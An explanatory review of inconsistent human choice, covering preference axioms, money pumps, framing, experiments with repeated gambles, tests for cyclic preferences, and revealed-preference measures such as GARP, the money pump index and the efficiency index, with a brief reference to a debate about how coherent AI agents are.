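# Inconsistency in human action, and whether agents need to be coherent

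## What counts as incoherent action

Human choices are often inconsistent. A person may put one price on an hour of their time on Monday and a very different price on Tuesday, switch between two options when only the description changes, or do something they had decided not to do. Economists, psychologists and philosophers call choices or preferences inconsistent, or incoherent, when no single consistent ranking of the options could explain them all. Much of economic theory assumes that people have such a ranking, which is one reason researchers have spent decades looking for departures from it. Philosophers also ask how far something can fall short of coherence and still be an agent, meaning something that has aims and acts on them.

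### Preferences, rankings and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's own evaluation of one thing relative to another, as in "she prefers X to Y". Wanting X is different because it doesn't require comparing X with anything else. Choices are good evidence of preferences, and economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what a person chose when they could have afforded something else. But people also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery.

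A person's preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. They are transitive if the person prefers A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C. When both conditions hold over a finite list of options, there is a utility function u, which assigns each option a number so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 works as well as 900, 14, 2, and people do not need to have such numbers in mind for the theory to apply to them.

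Completeness is often too much to ask. To use the encyclopedia's example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and more thought may not help. This gap in her preferences is compatible with coherence, because she could settle the question either way and still have a consistent ranking. Cyclic preferences are incoherent because no assignment of utilities fits them. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

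People can have sensible reasons for preferences that form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) imagines a job candidate in 1955 choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate will accept slightly lower pay for one step up in rank, and so prefers A to B and B to C. Across two steps, the difference in pay matters more, so the candidate prefers C to A. Suppose the candidate holds A, and the dean offers to exchange it for C for a $20 bribe, then C for B for another $20, then B for A for a third. The candidate considers each trade an improvement, but ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. Philosophers dispute whether it proves that cyclic preferences are irrational, partly because a candidate who foresaw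 all three offers might refuse the first.

### An inconsistent trade-off

Incoherence can leave people worse off even when nobody exploits it. On Monday someone pays £30 for a taxi that saves 20 minutes, which is worthwhile only if they value an hour of their time at £90 or more. On Tuesday the same person spends an hour crossing town to save £5, which is worthwhile only if they value an hour at £5 or less. No single value for an hour of their time justifies both choices.

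Something has gone wrong here, whatever the person's time is worth to them. Without the taxi they would have kept £30 and lost 20 minutes, and without the errand they would have lost £5 and kept an hour, so doing neither would have left them £25 and 40 minutes better off. Their choices over the two days were a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect that matters to the chooser and better in none. Neither decision is a mistake on its own, since an hour is worth £100 to some people and £3 to others. The mistake is in the combination, and people rarely consider Monday's taxi and Tuesday's errand together.

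The same arithmetic applies to any two goods. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3, she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, however much she values an orange.

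The hours (or the oranges) must be alike to the person for the choices to be inconsistent. Monday's 20 minutes were worth more to them than usual if the taxi got them to a job interview, and Tuesday's hour was no sacrifice if they enjoy the walk across town. A trade-off is inconsistent only when someone exchanges the same two goods at different rates without a reason they would themselves accept.

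A well-known experiment comes close to the taxi case. *Consumer choices with variations in item price, delay, and opportunity cost* (McKerchar and Mazur, 2022) recounts that in 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to another shop to save $5. Most would for a $15 item, but most would not for a $125 item. Both trips save $5 for 20 minutes of driving, or $15 an hour. Someone who makes the first trip but refuses the second treats an hour as worth less than $15 in one case and more than $15 in the other.

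### Noise, framing and weakness of will

Incoherent choices have different sources, and it matters which one is at work, because they call for different tests and probably different remedies.

Noise is variation in what a person chooses when they face the same decision more than once, beyond what changes in the options or their aims can explain. Someone choosing between two similar flats may pick one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, for no reason that they or anyone else could find. Noise need not push choices in any particular direction.

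Unlike noise, systematic dependence on wording or context shifts choices in a particular direction. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, argued that people's preferences can change when the same decision problem is described differently, contrary to the principle that the description alone should make no difference. The $5 saving is an example of this effect, which psychologists call framing, because it seems large against a price of $15 but small against one of $125. Since the effect has a direction, a shopkeeper can predict and use it, which nobody can do with pure noise. An experimenter detects noise by repeating a question word for word, and framing by changing only the wording.

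Akrasia, or weakness of will, is freely acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The act conflicts with the judgement, but the person's choices can still be consistent with one another. For example, a man who believes he should give up smoking but smokes twenty cigarettes a day for thirty years is choosing consistently, so a test that looked only at his purchases would not detect the conflict.

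Akrasia, or weakness of will, is easily confused with a change of preference over time. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has long argued that people tend to switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as both draw near. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If the pattern holds, after fifty days she will prefer the single apple. This is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. If she sincerely thinks at that moment that the single apple is the better choice, she disagrees with her earlier self but does not show weakness of will. She does show it if she takes the apple while still thinking she should wait. The two cases look the same from outside, so telling them apart requires some evidence of what she thought as she reached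 for the apple.

### Behaviour that only looks incoherent

Much apparent inconsistency disappears once an observer knows more about the person. Tastes change, so someone who loved a dish at twenty may hate it at sixty. These preferences do not conflict, because she never held both at once. Beliefs change too. A person who stops buying fluoride toothpaste after years of using it may care about her teeth as much as before but no longer believe that fluoride prevents cavities.

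The options a person is offered can give him new information. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. Adding an option he did not want has reversed his choice between tea and going home, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. But he changed his choice because he learned something about his friend from the offer.

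People also pursue several goals in turn, which can make their actions look circular to an observer who records only where they go. Yudkowsky repeats a joke by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. But someone with a home in one city, a job in another and parents in the third may make the same trips every week without wasting any time, because after five days of work, visiting their parents is worth more to them than a sixth day of work.

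An action can also look incoherent because the observer has missed a rule the agent is following. The standard example is the polite dinner guest in Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). When one apple is left in the fruit basket, the guest takes nothing, but when two are left, he takes one. His preference between an apple and nothing reverses, though the only difference is an extra apple that he does not eat. This violates property alpha, which says that someone who chooses an option from a large set should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. The guest is plainly not confused, since he is following a rule against taking the last apple.

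Sen argued from such cases that no one can decide whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. An obvious objection is that the observer has described the options badly. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts, and a guest who ranks them differently has a perfectly good ranking. This seems right, but redescription needs a limit, because it can make any behaviour look consistent. The taxi rider, for example, could be said to value time more on Mondays. But the guest would defend his rule if asked, while hardly anyone would defend valuing an hour more because it is Monday. Anyone who makes the objection therefore has to accept most of Sen's point, because the judgement still depends on what the person cares about, and somebody has to find that out.

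Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig add in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that a fixed strategy can produce inconsistent behaviour. In their version of the example, the guest takes the last item of food only when everyone else has had one. His choices change with the contents of the basket, even though he follows the same rule throughout. This complicates the study of human inconsistency, because researchers usually see the choices and have to guess at the rule.

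### How often, how much and by which rule

People are inconsistent, but saying so is not very informative without a rate, because a shopper who violates the transitivity axiom once in a thousand choices counts as inconsistent, and so does one who violates it every third time.

The $5 saving shows how much the rate matters. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a register of replications, reports the result from Many Labs 2, a large replication project with 7,228 participants in this test. Of those who read about a cheap item, 49% would make the trip, compared with 32% of those who read about a costly one. The difference is almost certainly not due to chance. But different people answered the two versions, so the figures show only that at least 17% of people would have answered the other version differently. The true share could be exactly 17%, or well above that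 if some people switch in the opposite direction. Only an experiment that asks the same people both questions can show which.

The size of an inconsistency matters as well as its frequency. The person who buys time at £90 an hour and sells it at £5 loses £28.33 every time they sell 20 minutes and buy them back. Someone who buys at £15 and sells at £14 is also incoherent, but loses only 33p. A test that sorts people into consistent and inconsistent doesn't distinguish between these two.

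Finally, people can be incoherent by different standards. Arkes and colleagues list fourteen supposed fallacies and the rule that each one breaks. The rules include elementary logic, transitivity, Bayes' rule for updating probabilities and consistency over time. Breaking one rule implies little about whether a person breaks the others, and a person can follow them all and still be wrong. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives 1% to the possibility that it does, has coherent beliefs. Someone who gives 99.9% to HIV being the cause and 1% to its not being the cause is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but is far closer to the truth and would make much better decisions about treatment. Choices can likewise be consistent and still be terrible.

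### Coherence mechanisms

Suppose the taxi rider notices that her choices on Monday and Tuesday conflict, and decides that from now on an hour of her time is worth £15. She now refuses both the taxi and the errand. She has used a coherence mechanism, which is any process in or around an agent that detects and removes conflicts among its preferences, plans or trade-offs. A household budget can also serve this purpose, as can a spouse who reads the bank statement.

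Grace (2022) suggests in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that how consistently something evaluates its options may be separate from how strongly it tends to make itself more consistent. She raises this while discussing whether advanced AI systems would come to pursue goals single-mindedly. A thermostat is consistent but has no tendency to make itself more consistent. A person who draws up a budget every January and abandons it by March tends to try to become more consistent but makes little progress.

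Repairing an inconsistency doesn't always work, either. Grace imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas level with oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and corrects this by ranking them equal, but its preferences still form a loop. Removing the loop requires looking at all of it, and the number of possible loops grows quickly with the number of options. With 150 options, there are 11,175 pairs and more than half a million sets of three.

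Grace argues that no physical system can strictly maximise a utility function, because the computation is intractable. She calls anything that pushes towards goals without strictly maximising a utility function a pseudo-agent, a definition that covers every human being. Most people would still call humans agents, since they hold jobs, raise children and plan holidays. But human incoherence does not by itself show that an agent can do without a coherence mechanism, because people might have mechanisms that work tolerably well and let some conflicts through. Showing that would require evidence that people still act effectively on their aims in the parts of life where large conflicts persist and nothing is removing them.

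## Experiments that ask for the same choice more than once

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give the same person the same choice several times within an hour. In that time the person learns nothing new about the options, and their tastes and circumstances hardly change. This rules out most explanations for a changed answer other than inconsistency. Many of these experiments use gambles for small sums, because an experimenter can describe a gamble completely in one line and pay it out at the end of the session.

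### The same question again

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose one gamble from each of ten different pairs. In one pair, the first gamble paid $1.90 with 75% probability and $3.85 otherwise, while the second paid $0.80 or $4.70 with equal probability. Every pair came up three times in the same form, with other questions in between, and nobody told the students to expect repeats.

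In six of the pairs one gamble was clearly better, and at most 6% of the students changed their answer on any one of them. In each of the other four pairs, neither gamble was clearly better, and between 39% and 51% of the students did not give the same answer all three times. Those students gave one answer twice and the other once, so two of the three possible pairs of their answers disagree. The probability that an answer changes between two presentations of one of these four questions is therefore two-thirds of those figures, or 26% to 34%. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found a similar rate among about 94 students at Ohio State University who had said they wanted to choose consistently. Each student faced two repeated choices, and together they contradicted themselves 52 times, or in 28% of cases.

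Ninety per cent of the Los Angeles students changed their mind on at least one question. That is close to the 91% these rates would produce if every student were equally likely to waver on a given hard question, and wavering on one had no bearing on the next. So nearly every student seems to have been a little inconsistent.

Agranov and Ortoleva then asked seven of the questions again, three times in a row, and told the students they were repeating them. Even so, 71% changed their answer to at least one question. Forgetfulness can't explain this, and a change of mood within a few seconds seems unlikely. When asked why, 79% of the students who had switched said they did it deliberately, and they typically talked about hedging or diversifying.

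Hedging makes less sense here than it does with investments, because the experimenters paid each student for only one of these rounds, picked at random. A student who alternates between two gambles is therefore choosing a lottery over which gamble she will get. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, a gamble is worth the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If one gamble is worth 10 to her and the other 8, an even mixture is worth 9, so she should take the better gamble every time. Deliberate switching violates this theory, but a student could still be coherent in a broader sense by consistently ranking the mixture above both gambles, so some of the changed answers are not noise.

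Other evidence suggests that many people do like to randomise. In the same experiment, 29% of the students paid five cents at least once to have a computer flip a coin for them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, openly offered randomisation alongside each pair of options, and most subjects chose it in most questions. Noise probably still explains some of the switching, though. In the 2015 experiment, 23% of the students switched only when the repeats were far apart, as people would if their evaluations drifted during the session. Agranov and Ortoleva also acknowledge that they can't rule out tastes that fluctuate from one question to the next.

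The students may have had little reason to care about their answers. The expected payouts in a hard pair differed by at most 36 cents, and each round had a one in 61 chance of counting, so choosing the gamble with the lower expected payout reduced a student's expected earnings by at most about 0.6 cents. The experimenters therefore ran one hard question with stakes ten times as high, and half of the subjects still gave different answers across three announced repetitions. Subjects also switched in choices without gambles, including 34% of those who chose between sums of money at different dates and 42% of those who chose how to divide money among participants.

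### Cycles

Changing one's mind about a close call is a mild form of incoherence. Cyclic preferences are more serious, because no utility function fits them. Amos Tversky's 1969 study is the best-known search for cycles. He built five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, in which the chance of winning rose slightly each time the prize fell. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will take the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles. The same person may take the better odds when choosing between the first and last gambles, where the difference is too big to ignore, and that completes a cycle.

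Tversky gave eight students each of the ten possible pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between. Because the students sometimes changed their answers, he used a version of transitivity that allows some variation, called weak stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should choose A over C at least half the time. Some students broke the rule, and Tversky concluded that people can have intransitive preferences.

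Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober replied in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person can break the rule without ever having a cyclic preference. They imagine a doctoral student, Jim, who lets his adviser pick where to meet. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks whichever place is closer. Jim suspects that she is irrational because she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her ranking is transitive every day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices from all three days.

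Regenwetter and colleagues proposed a different test, which asks whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. Suppose that another adviser chooses A over B on 90% of occasions and B over C on 90%. The two preferences must then hold together on at least 80% of occasions, since each fails on only 10%. If his ranking is transitive each time, he prefers A to C on all of those occasions, so he must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. An adviser who does so only 70% of the time can't have been transitive throughout, however much his ranking shifts. In general, writing P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B, the test requires that

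P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

This condition is called the triangle inequality. Jim's adviser fails Tversky's test but satisfies the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The second adviser passes Tversky's test but violates the triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 data sets of answers pooled across participants, and only four showed statistically significant violations. Chance alone would produce about five at the usual 5% threshold. They also point out that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical method and found that only one of his violations remained significant.

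Those results undermine the old evidence for cycles but do not show that people are transitive, because the triangle inequality is easy to satisfy. Someone could spend half her time preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half preferring the reverse. She is never transitive, yet she chooses each option half the time in every pair, so the sum in the inequality is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5, well below the limit of 1. Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have not settled whether people are transitive. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent studies failed to reproduce his pattern. Ranyard, Taylor and their co-authors reviewed six replications in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and found many individuals who broke weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways, but Jim's adviser would also break it predictably.

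Choice frequencies alone can't show whether noise or cyclic preferences cause the cycles, so Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani also used response times in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024). People usually decide faster and make fewer errors when they clearly prefer one option. If noise causes the cycles, each cycle should contain at least one slow choice, where the person was nearly indifferent. If the preferences really are cyclic, many cycles should contain only fast choices.

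The three economists looked for such cycles in two existing sets of repeated lottery choices, counting a choice as fast if it took less time than the participant's median. In the first data set, the average participant broke weak stochastic transitivity in about 20 of 95 possible cycles, and every choice was fast in 54% of those violations. In the second, the average was 47 of 306, and every choice was fast in 90% of them. If speed were unrelated to the violations, all three choices in a cycle of three would be fast only about one time in eight. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then developed a stricter test for preferences that no pattern of noise could have produced, and concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations were real.

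This is the best evidence so far that some people have cyclic preferences, at least while they are answering questions about gambles. The most frequent cycles also make psychological sense. Participants repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which brought them back to the gamble they started with. The job candidate who traded pay for rank one step at a time had the same pattern of preferences. But a fast answer is not necessarily a considered one. Someone who glances at the prizes and picks the larger will answer quickly and predictably, but might still be embarrassed to see the whole cycle written down.

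### The same choice in another form

People also contradict themselves when an experimenter asks for the same preference in two different ways. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people bets such as these:

- The P bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

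On average the two bets are worth almost the same. The expected value of the P bet is (35 × $4 − 1 × $1)/36, or $3.86, and that of the $ bet is (11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50)/36, or $3.85. A person could sensibly prefer either one. But many people said they would rather play the P bet and then priced the $ bet higher. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

Suppose the lowest price someone would accept is $3 for the P bet and $5 for the $ bet. She would then rather have $4 in cash than the P bet, and rather have the $ bet than $4. If she also prefers the P bet to the $ bet, her preferences form a cycle. The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws her attention to the $16 prize, while choosing between the bets draws it to the odds.

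Reversals may occur because people ask too much when they set a selling price, as they would when haggling. If so, market experience should reduce them, but the experiments that Arkes and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. Cox and Grether had people bid for the bets in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the bet is worth to you, and reversals fell substantially over five rounds. Wedell and Böckenholt found far fewer reversals when people imagined playing each bet many times, which makes the average payout matter more. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money. In an experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, market experience eliminated the standard reversal but increased the opposite one, in which people choose the $ bet but put a higher price on the P bet.

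Reversals fall much more reliably when an experimenter trades against the people who show them. In one such study, the reversal rate was 33% before the trading began. A single session without feedback can therefore show that people start out inconsistent, but it gives little evidence about whether they would stay that way if it cost them money.

The question about driving to save $5 involves an even simpler change of form. In Tversky and Kahneman's original version, people imagined buying a jacket and a calculator, and a salesman told them that the calculator was $5 cheaper at another branch, a 20-minute drive away. For one group the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, and for the other group the prices were swapped. Both groups would therefore spend $140 in total, or $135 if they made the trip. Yet 68% said they would make the trip when the calculator cost $15, and only 29% when it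 cost $125.

The gap implies that at least 39% of participants would have answered the other version differently. In the later Many Labs replication, the figure was at least 17%. People seem to judge the saving as a percentage of the price. That percentage is a reasonable guide to whether a shop is overcharging, but it is irrelevant to whether $5 is worth a 20-minute drive.

### Showing people their own violations

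None of these experiments shows that the participants were mistaken by their own standards. Someone who hears that her choices form a cycle might reply that she likes them that way. Nielsen and Rehbeck designed an experiment to test whether people see such choices as mistakes. They first showed 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, six rules of consistent choice, using coloured circles in place of gambles. For each rule, a subject could either let the rule determine her choice or choose for herself, knowing that the experimenters might apply the rule to a real gamble and pay her the result. About 85% of the subjects endorsed any given rule. To check that they weren't agreeing to everything, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "If A is preferred to B and B to C, choose C over A", and only about 10% accepted.

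The students then answered 33 questions about gambles with prizes of up to $30. Endorsing a rule made no detectable difference to whether they followed it. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't endorsed it, a gap small enough to be chance.

These rates don't show how often people break the rules in daily life, because Nielsen and Rehbeck deliberately picked questions that had led people to break them in earlier studies. The choice of questions matters a lot for the rule of dominance, which requires people to take a gamble if it offers at least as good a chance as the alternative of winning any given amount or more. Of the students who endorsed this rule, 85% broke it at least once in four questions. But people follow it when they can see that it applies. Hardly any of the students in Los Angeles wavered on their dominance questions,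 which included a choice between a certain $4.90 and a certain $5.15.

In the last stage, the experimenters showed each student every conflict between a rule she had endorsed and the choices she had made. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The table shows the percentage of violations that led to each outcome, by rule.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Made changes but still inconsistent |
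|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same choice when asked again | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Keep the same choice when a rejected option is removed | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Ignore a part that two gambles share, even if it changes | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Keep the same choice when both gambles are mixed with a third | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 | 1 |
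| All six | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |

Overall, students changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. They changed their choices much more often when the rule was simple. They did so about three-quarters of the time for the three rules at the top of the table, but only about a third of the time for the three at the bottom, which involve mixtures of gambles.

More than a third of the conflicts remained even though the student had seen the conflict on a screen and still endorsed the rule. This may be partly because fixing conflicts is tiresome. Students left 31% of conflicts unchanged at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version, choosing without the rule cost $1, so more students endorsed the rules and had more conflicts to deal with. In that version, the share left unchanged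 rose from 33% to 65%.

People may also have corrected their choices because they go along with whatever rule is in front of them. The laboratory results are some evidence against this, because students who resolved a conflict with one of the opposite rules changed their choices to fit it only 36% of the time, compared with 79% for the real rules. But Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, using only the rule about mixing both gambles with a third. Participants changed their choices to fit the real rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite also in 31%. For that rule, the revisions are poor evidence that people had recognised a mistake.

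Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. For only two rules, transitivity and the one about removing a rejected option, students were clearly more willing to correct choices that broke the real rule than choices that broke its opposite. For the rule about repeating a choice, so few students had endorsed the opposite that the comparison was almost impossible. The three economists then tested the rule about rejected options on 451 new participants recruited online in March 2025. These participants again corrected more of their violations of the real rule, an average of 21% compared with 7% for its opposite, but the average for the real rule in the original laboratory data had been 71%. Half of the new participants endorsed the opposite rule, which suggests that many had not understood it, so the lower rate may partly reflect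 inattention.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a very different conclusion. They suspected that placing sensible rules beside absurd ones had made the sensible rules look better than they deserved. In their experiment, 237 subjects in Bonn saw only four standard rules, under the neutral name of "choice assistants", and could revise all their choices whether or not they had broken anything. The gambles were also ones that a person might have a reason to choose inconsistently. In one pair, a single random draw determined the outcome of both:

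| Probability | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first dominates. But someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads that regret might take the second gamble even knowing that the first dominates it.

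Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject later corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule. They called it intentional if the subject kept breaking the rule and ended up declining it. Of the violations that fit either description, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The 70% figure is probably too high, because declining a rule in this experiment meant only that the subject preferred to make the choice personally, which is weaker than rejecting the rule. A subject who liked to decide for himself and clicked through the revision screens without changing anything would count as an intentional violator.

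The findings from Ohio and Bonn are easier to reconcile if people's willingness to correct themselves depends on whether they can find a reason for what they did. The Bonn subjects could see from the layout what they might regret. The Ohio students saw only a list of prizes and probabilities, and they usually changed their choices to follow the simplest rules. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people their own inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions and let them reconsider. The revised answers were more consistent on average. In each case an experimenter had already searched for the conflicts, and few people have that help when they spend their own money.

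## How far budget choices and purchases depart from one set of preferences

Because purchases have prices, they can show how much is at stake when someone is inconsistent, whereas counting contradictions shows only how often it happens. A purchase also provides more information than a choice between two gambles. A shopper who fills a basket for £40 has passed up every other basket she could have bought for £40 or less, so a few dozen purchases can be enough to test her consistency even if she never faces the same choice twice. Economists have applied this test to investment tasks and supermarket records.

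### Testing purchases for contradictions

Suppose a shopper faces prices p₁ on her first trip and buys basket x₁, then faces p₂ and buys x₂, and so on. Prices and baskets are lists with one number for each good, and p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. She directly reveals a preference for basket xᵢ over basket xⱼ if she bought xᵢ when xⱼ would have cost no more:

pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ.

If she directly reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C, she also reveals one for A over C, indirectly. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, requires that whenever she reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ, directly or indirectly,

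pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ.

Basket xᵢ can't have been cheaper than xⱼ when she bought xⱼ. If it had been, she could have bought xᵢ, which she likes at least as much, and had money left over.

Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, connects this rule to utility. A finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when there is a continuous utility function U, rising with the amount of every good, for which each purchase was the best the shopper could afford:

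U(xₜ) ≥ U(x) for every basket x with pₜ·x ≤ pₜ·xₜ.

The theorem lets economists test for consistency without knowing what the shopper likes.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives a small example of a record that fails. A shopper makes two purchases from three goods:

| | Prices | Basket bought | Cost of that basket | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
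| First purchase | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 2) | 11 | 8 |
| Second purchase | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | 9 | 7 |

She first paid 11 for (1, 1, 2) when (1, 2, 1) would have cost 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. She then paid 9 for (1, 2, 1) when (1, 1, 2) would have cost 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. She therefore paid extra each time for the basket she had the chance to buy for less on the other occasion. She spent 20 in total, and would have spent 15 if she had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order.

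### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A hypothetical trader who knew about this shopper could buy each basket at its lower price, for 8 + 7 = 15 in total, and sell it to her at the higher price she paid, for 11 + 9 = 20. The trader's profit of 5 is 25% of what she spent. In 2011, Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed this percentage as a measure of inconsistency and called it the money pump index.

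The same calculation works for longer cycles. If a shopper reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂, for x₂ over x₃, and so on up to xₘ and back to x₁, the index for that cycle is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₘ·(xₘ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₘ·xₘ].

A shopper's overall index is usually the average over all her cycles. Kader adds a third purchase to the example, which creates two more cycles of 12.5% and 20% and lowers the average to about 19%.

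The other common measure is the critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in 1972. It counts a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper actually spent. The score is the largest e, between 0 and 1, at which the contradictions disappear, so a fully consistent shopper scores 1. In Kader's example, the second purchase no longer reveals a preference once the 9 spent is reduced to just below 7, which gives a score of 7/9, or 0.78. Removing the contradiction at the first purchase would take a bigger cut, from 11 to below 8.

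Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, interpret a score of e as wasting up to a fraction 1 − e of the budget. This fraction is a maximum because the worst contradiction in the record determines the score. Someone who misreads one price badly can therefore score lower than someone who is slightly inconsistent in every purchase. The money pump index is a percentage of the money spent on the purchases in a cycle, so it can be high even for a shopper who contradicted herself only once in two years.

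### Investment choices in a Dutch panel

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 budget decisions to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each round, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one by choosing a point on a straight line on a graph. On one line, for example, they could have 20 points in blue and 41 in red, or 55.4 in blue and 17.6 in red. The points in the two accounts are the goods, and the slope of the line sets their relative price, which changed from round to round. After each choice, the computer selected one account with equal probability, and the participant lost the points in the other. At the end, the experimenters picked one round and paid a euro for every four points.

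The average efficiency score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Nearly a quarter of participants (22.8%) had no contradictions, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a common but arbitrary threshold for being close enough to consistent. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who picked a random point on every line, and those averaged 0.659. The least consistent tenth of the Dutch participants scored 0.676 or less, which is little or no better than the average random chooser.

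Some groups were more consistent than others, though the differences were small compared with the spread within each group. Budgets had to shrink by 5.1 percentage points more for older participants than for younger ones, and by 3.3 points more for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes.

The share of people with perfect scores depends on how demanding the test is. In the experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, subjects divided money among three assets instead of two, and 20 of 154 (13%) were perfectly consistent.

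Consistent choices in this task could still be bad. Because the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, a participant had no reason to care which was blue. Someone who put every point in the blue account in all 25 rounds would be perfectly consistent, but would accept a smaller prize at the same odds whenever blue was the more expensive account. To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's record with a copy in which the colours were swapped, and scored the two together. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

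For their best-known result, they compared the wealth of 517 households with the consistency of the person most involved in managing each household's money. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, one standard deviation more consistency was associated with 18% more wealth (15% to 19% across their main specifications). The association changed little when they controlled for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live, but it fell somewhat when they added scores from a three-question reasoning test.

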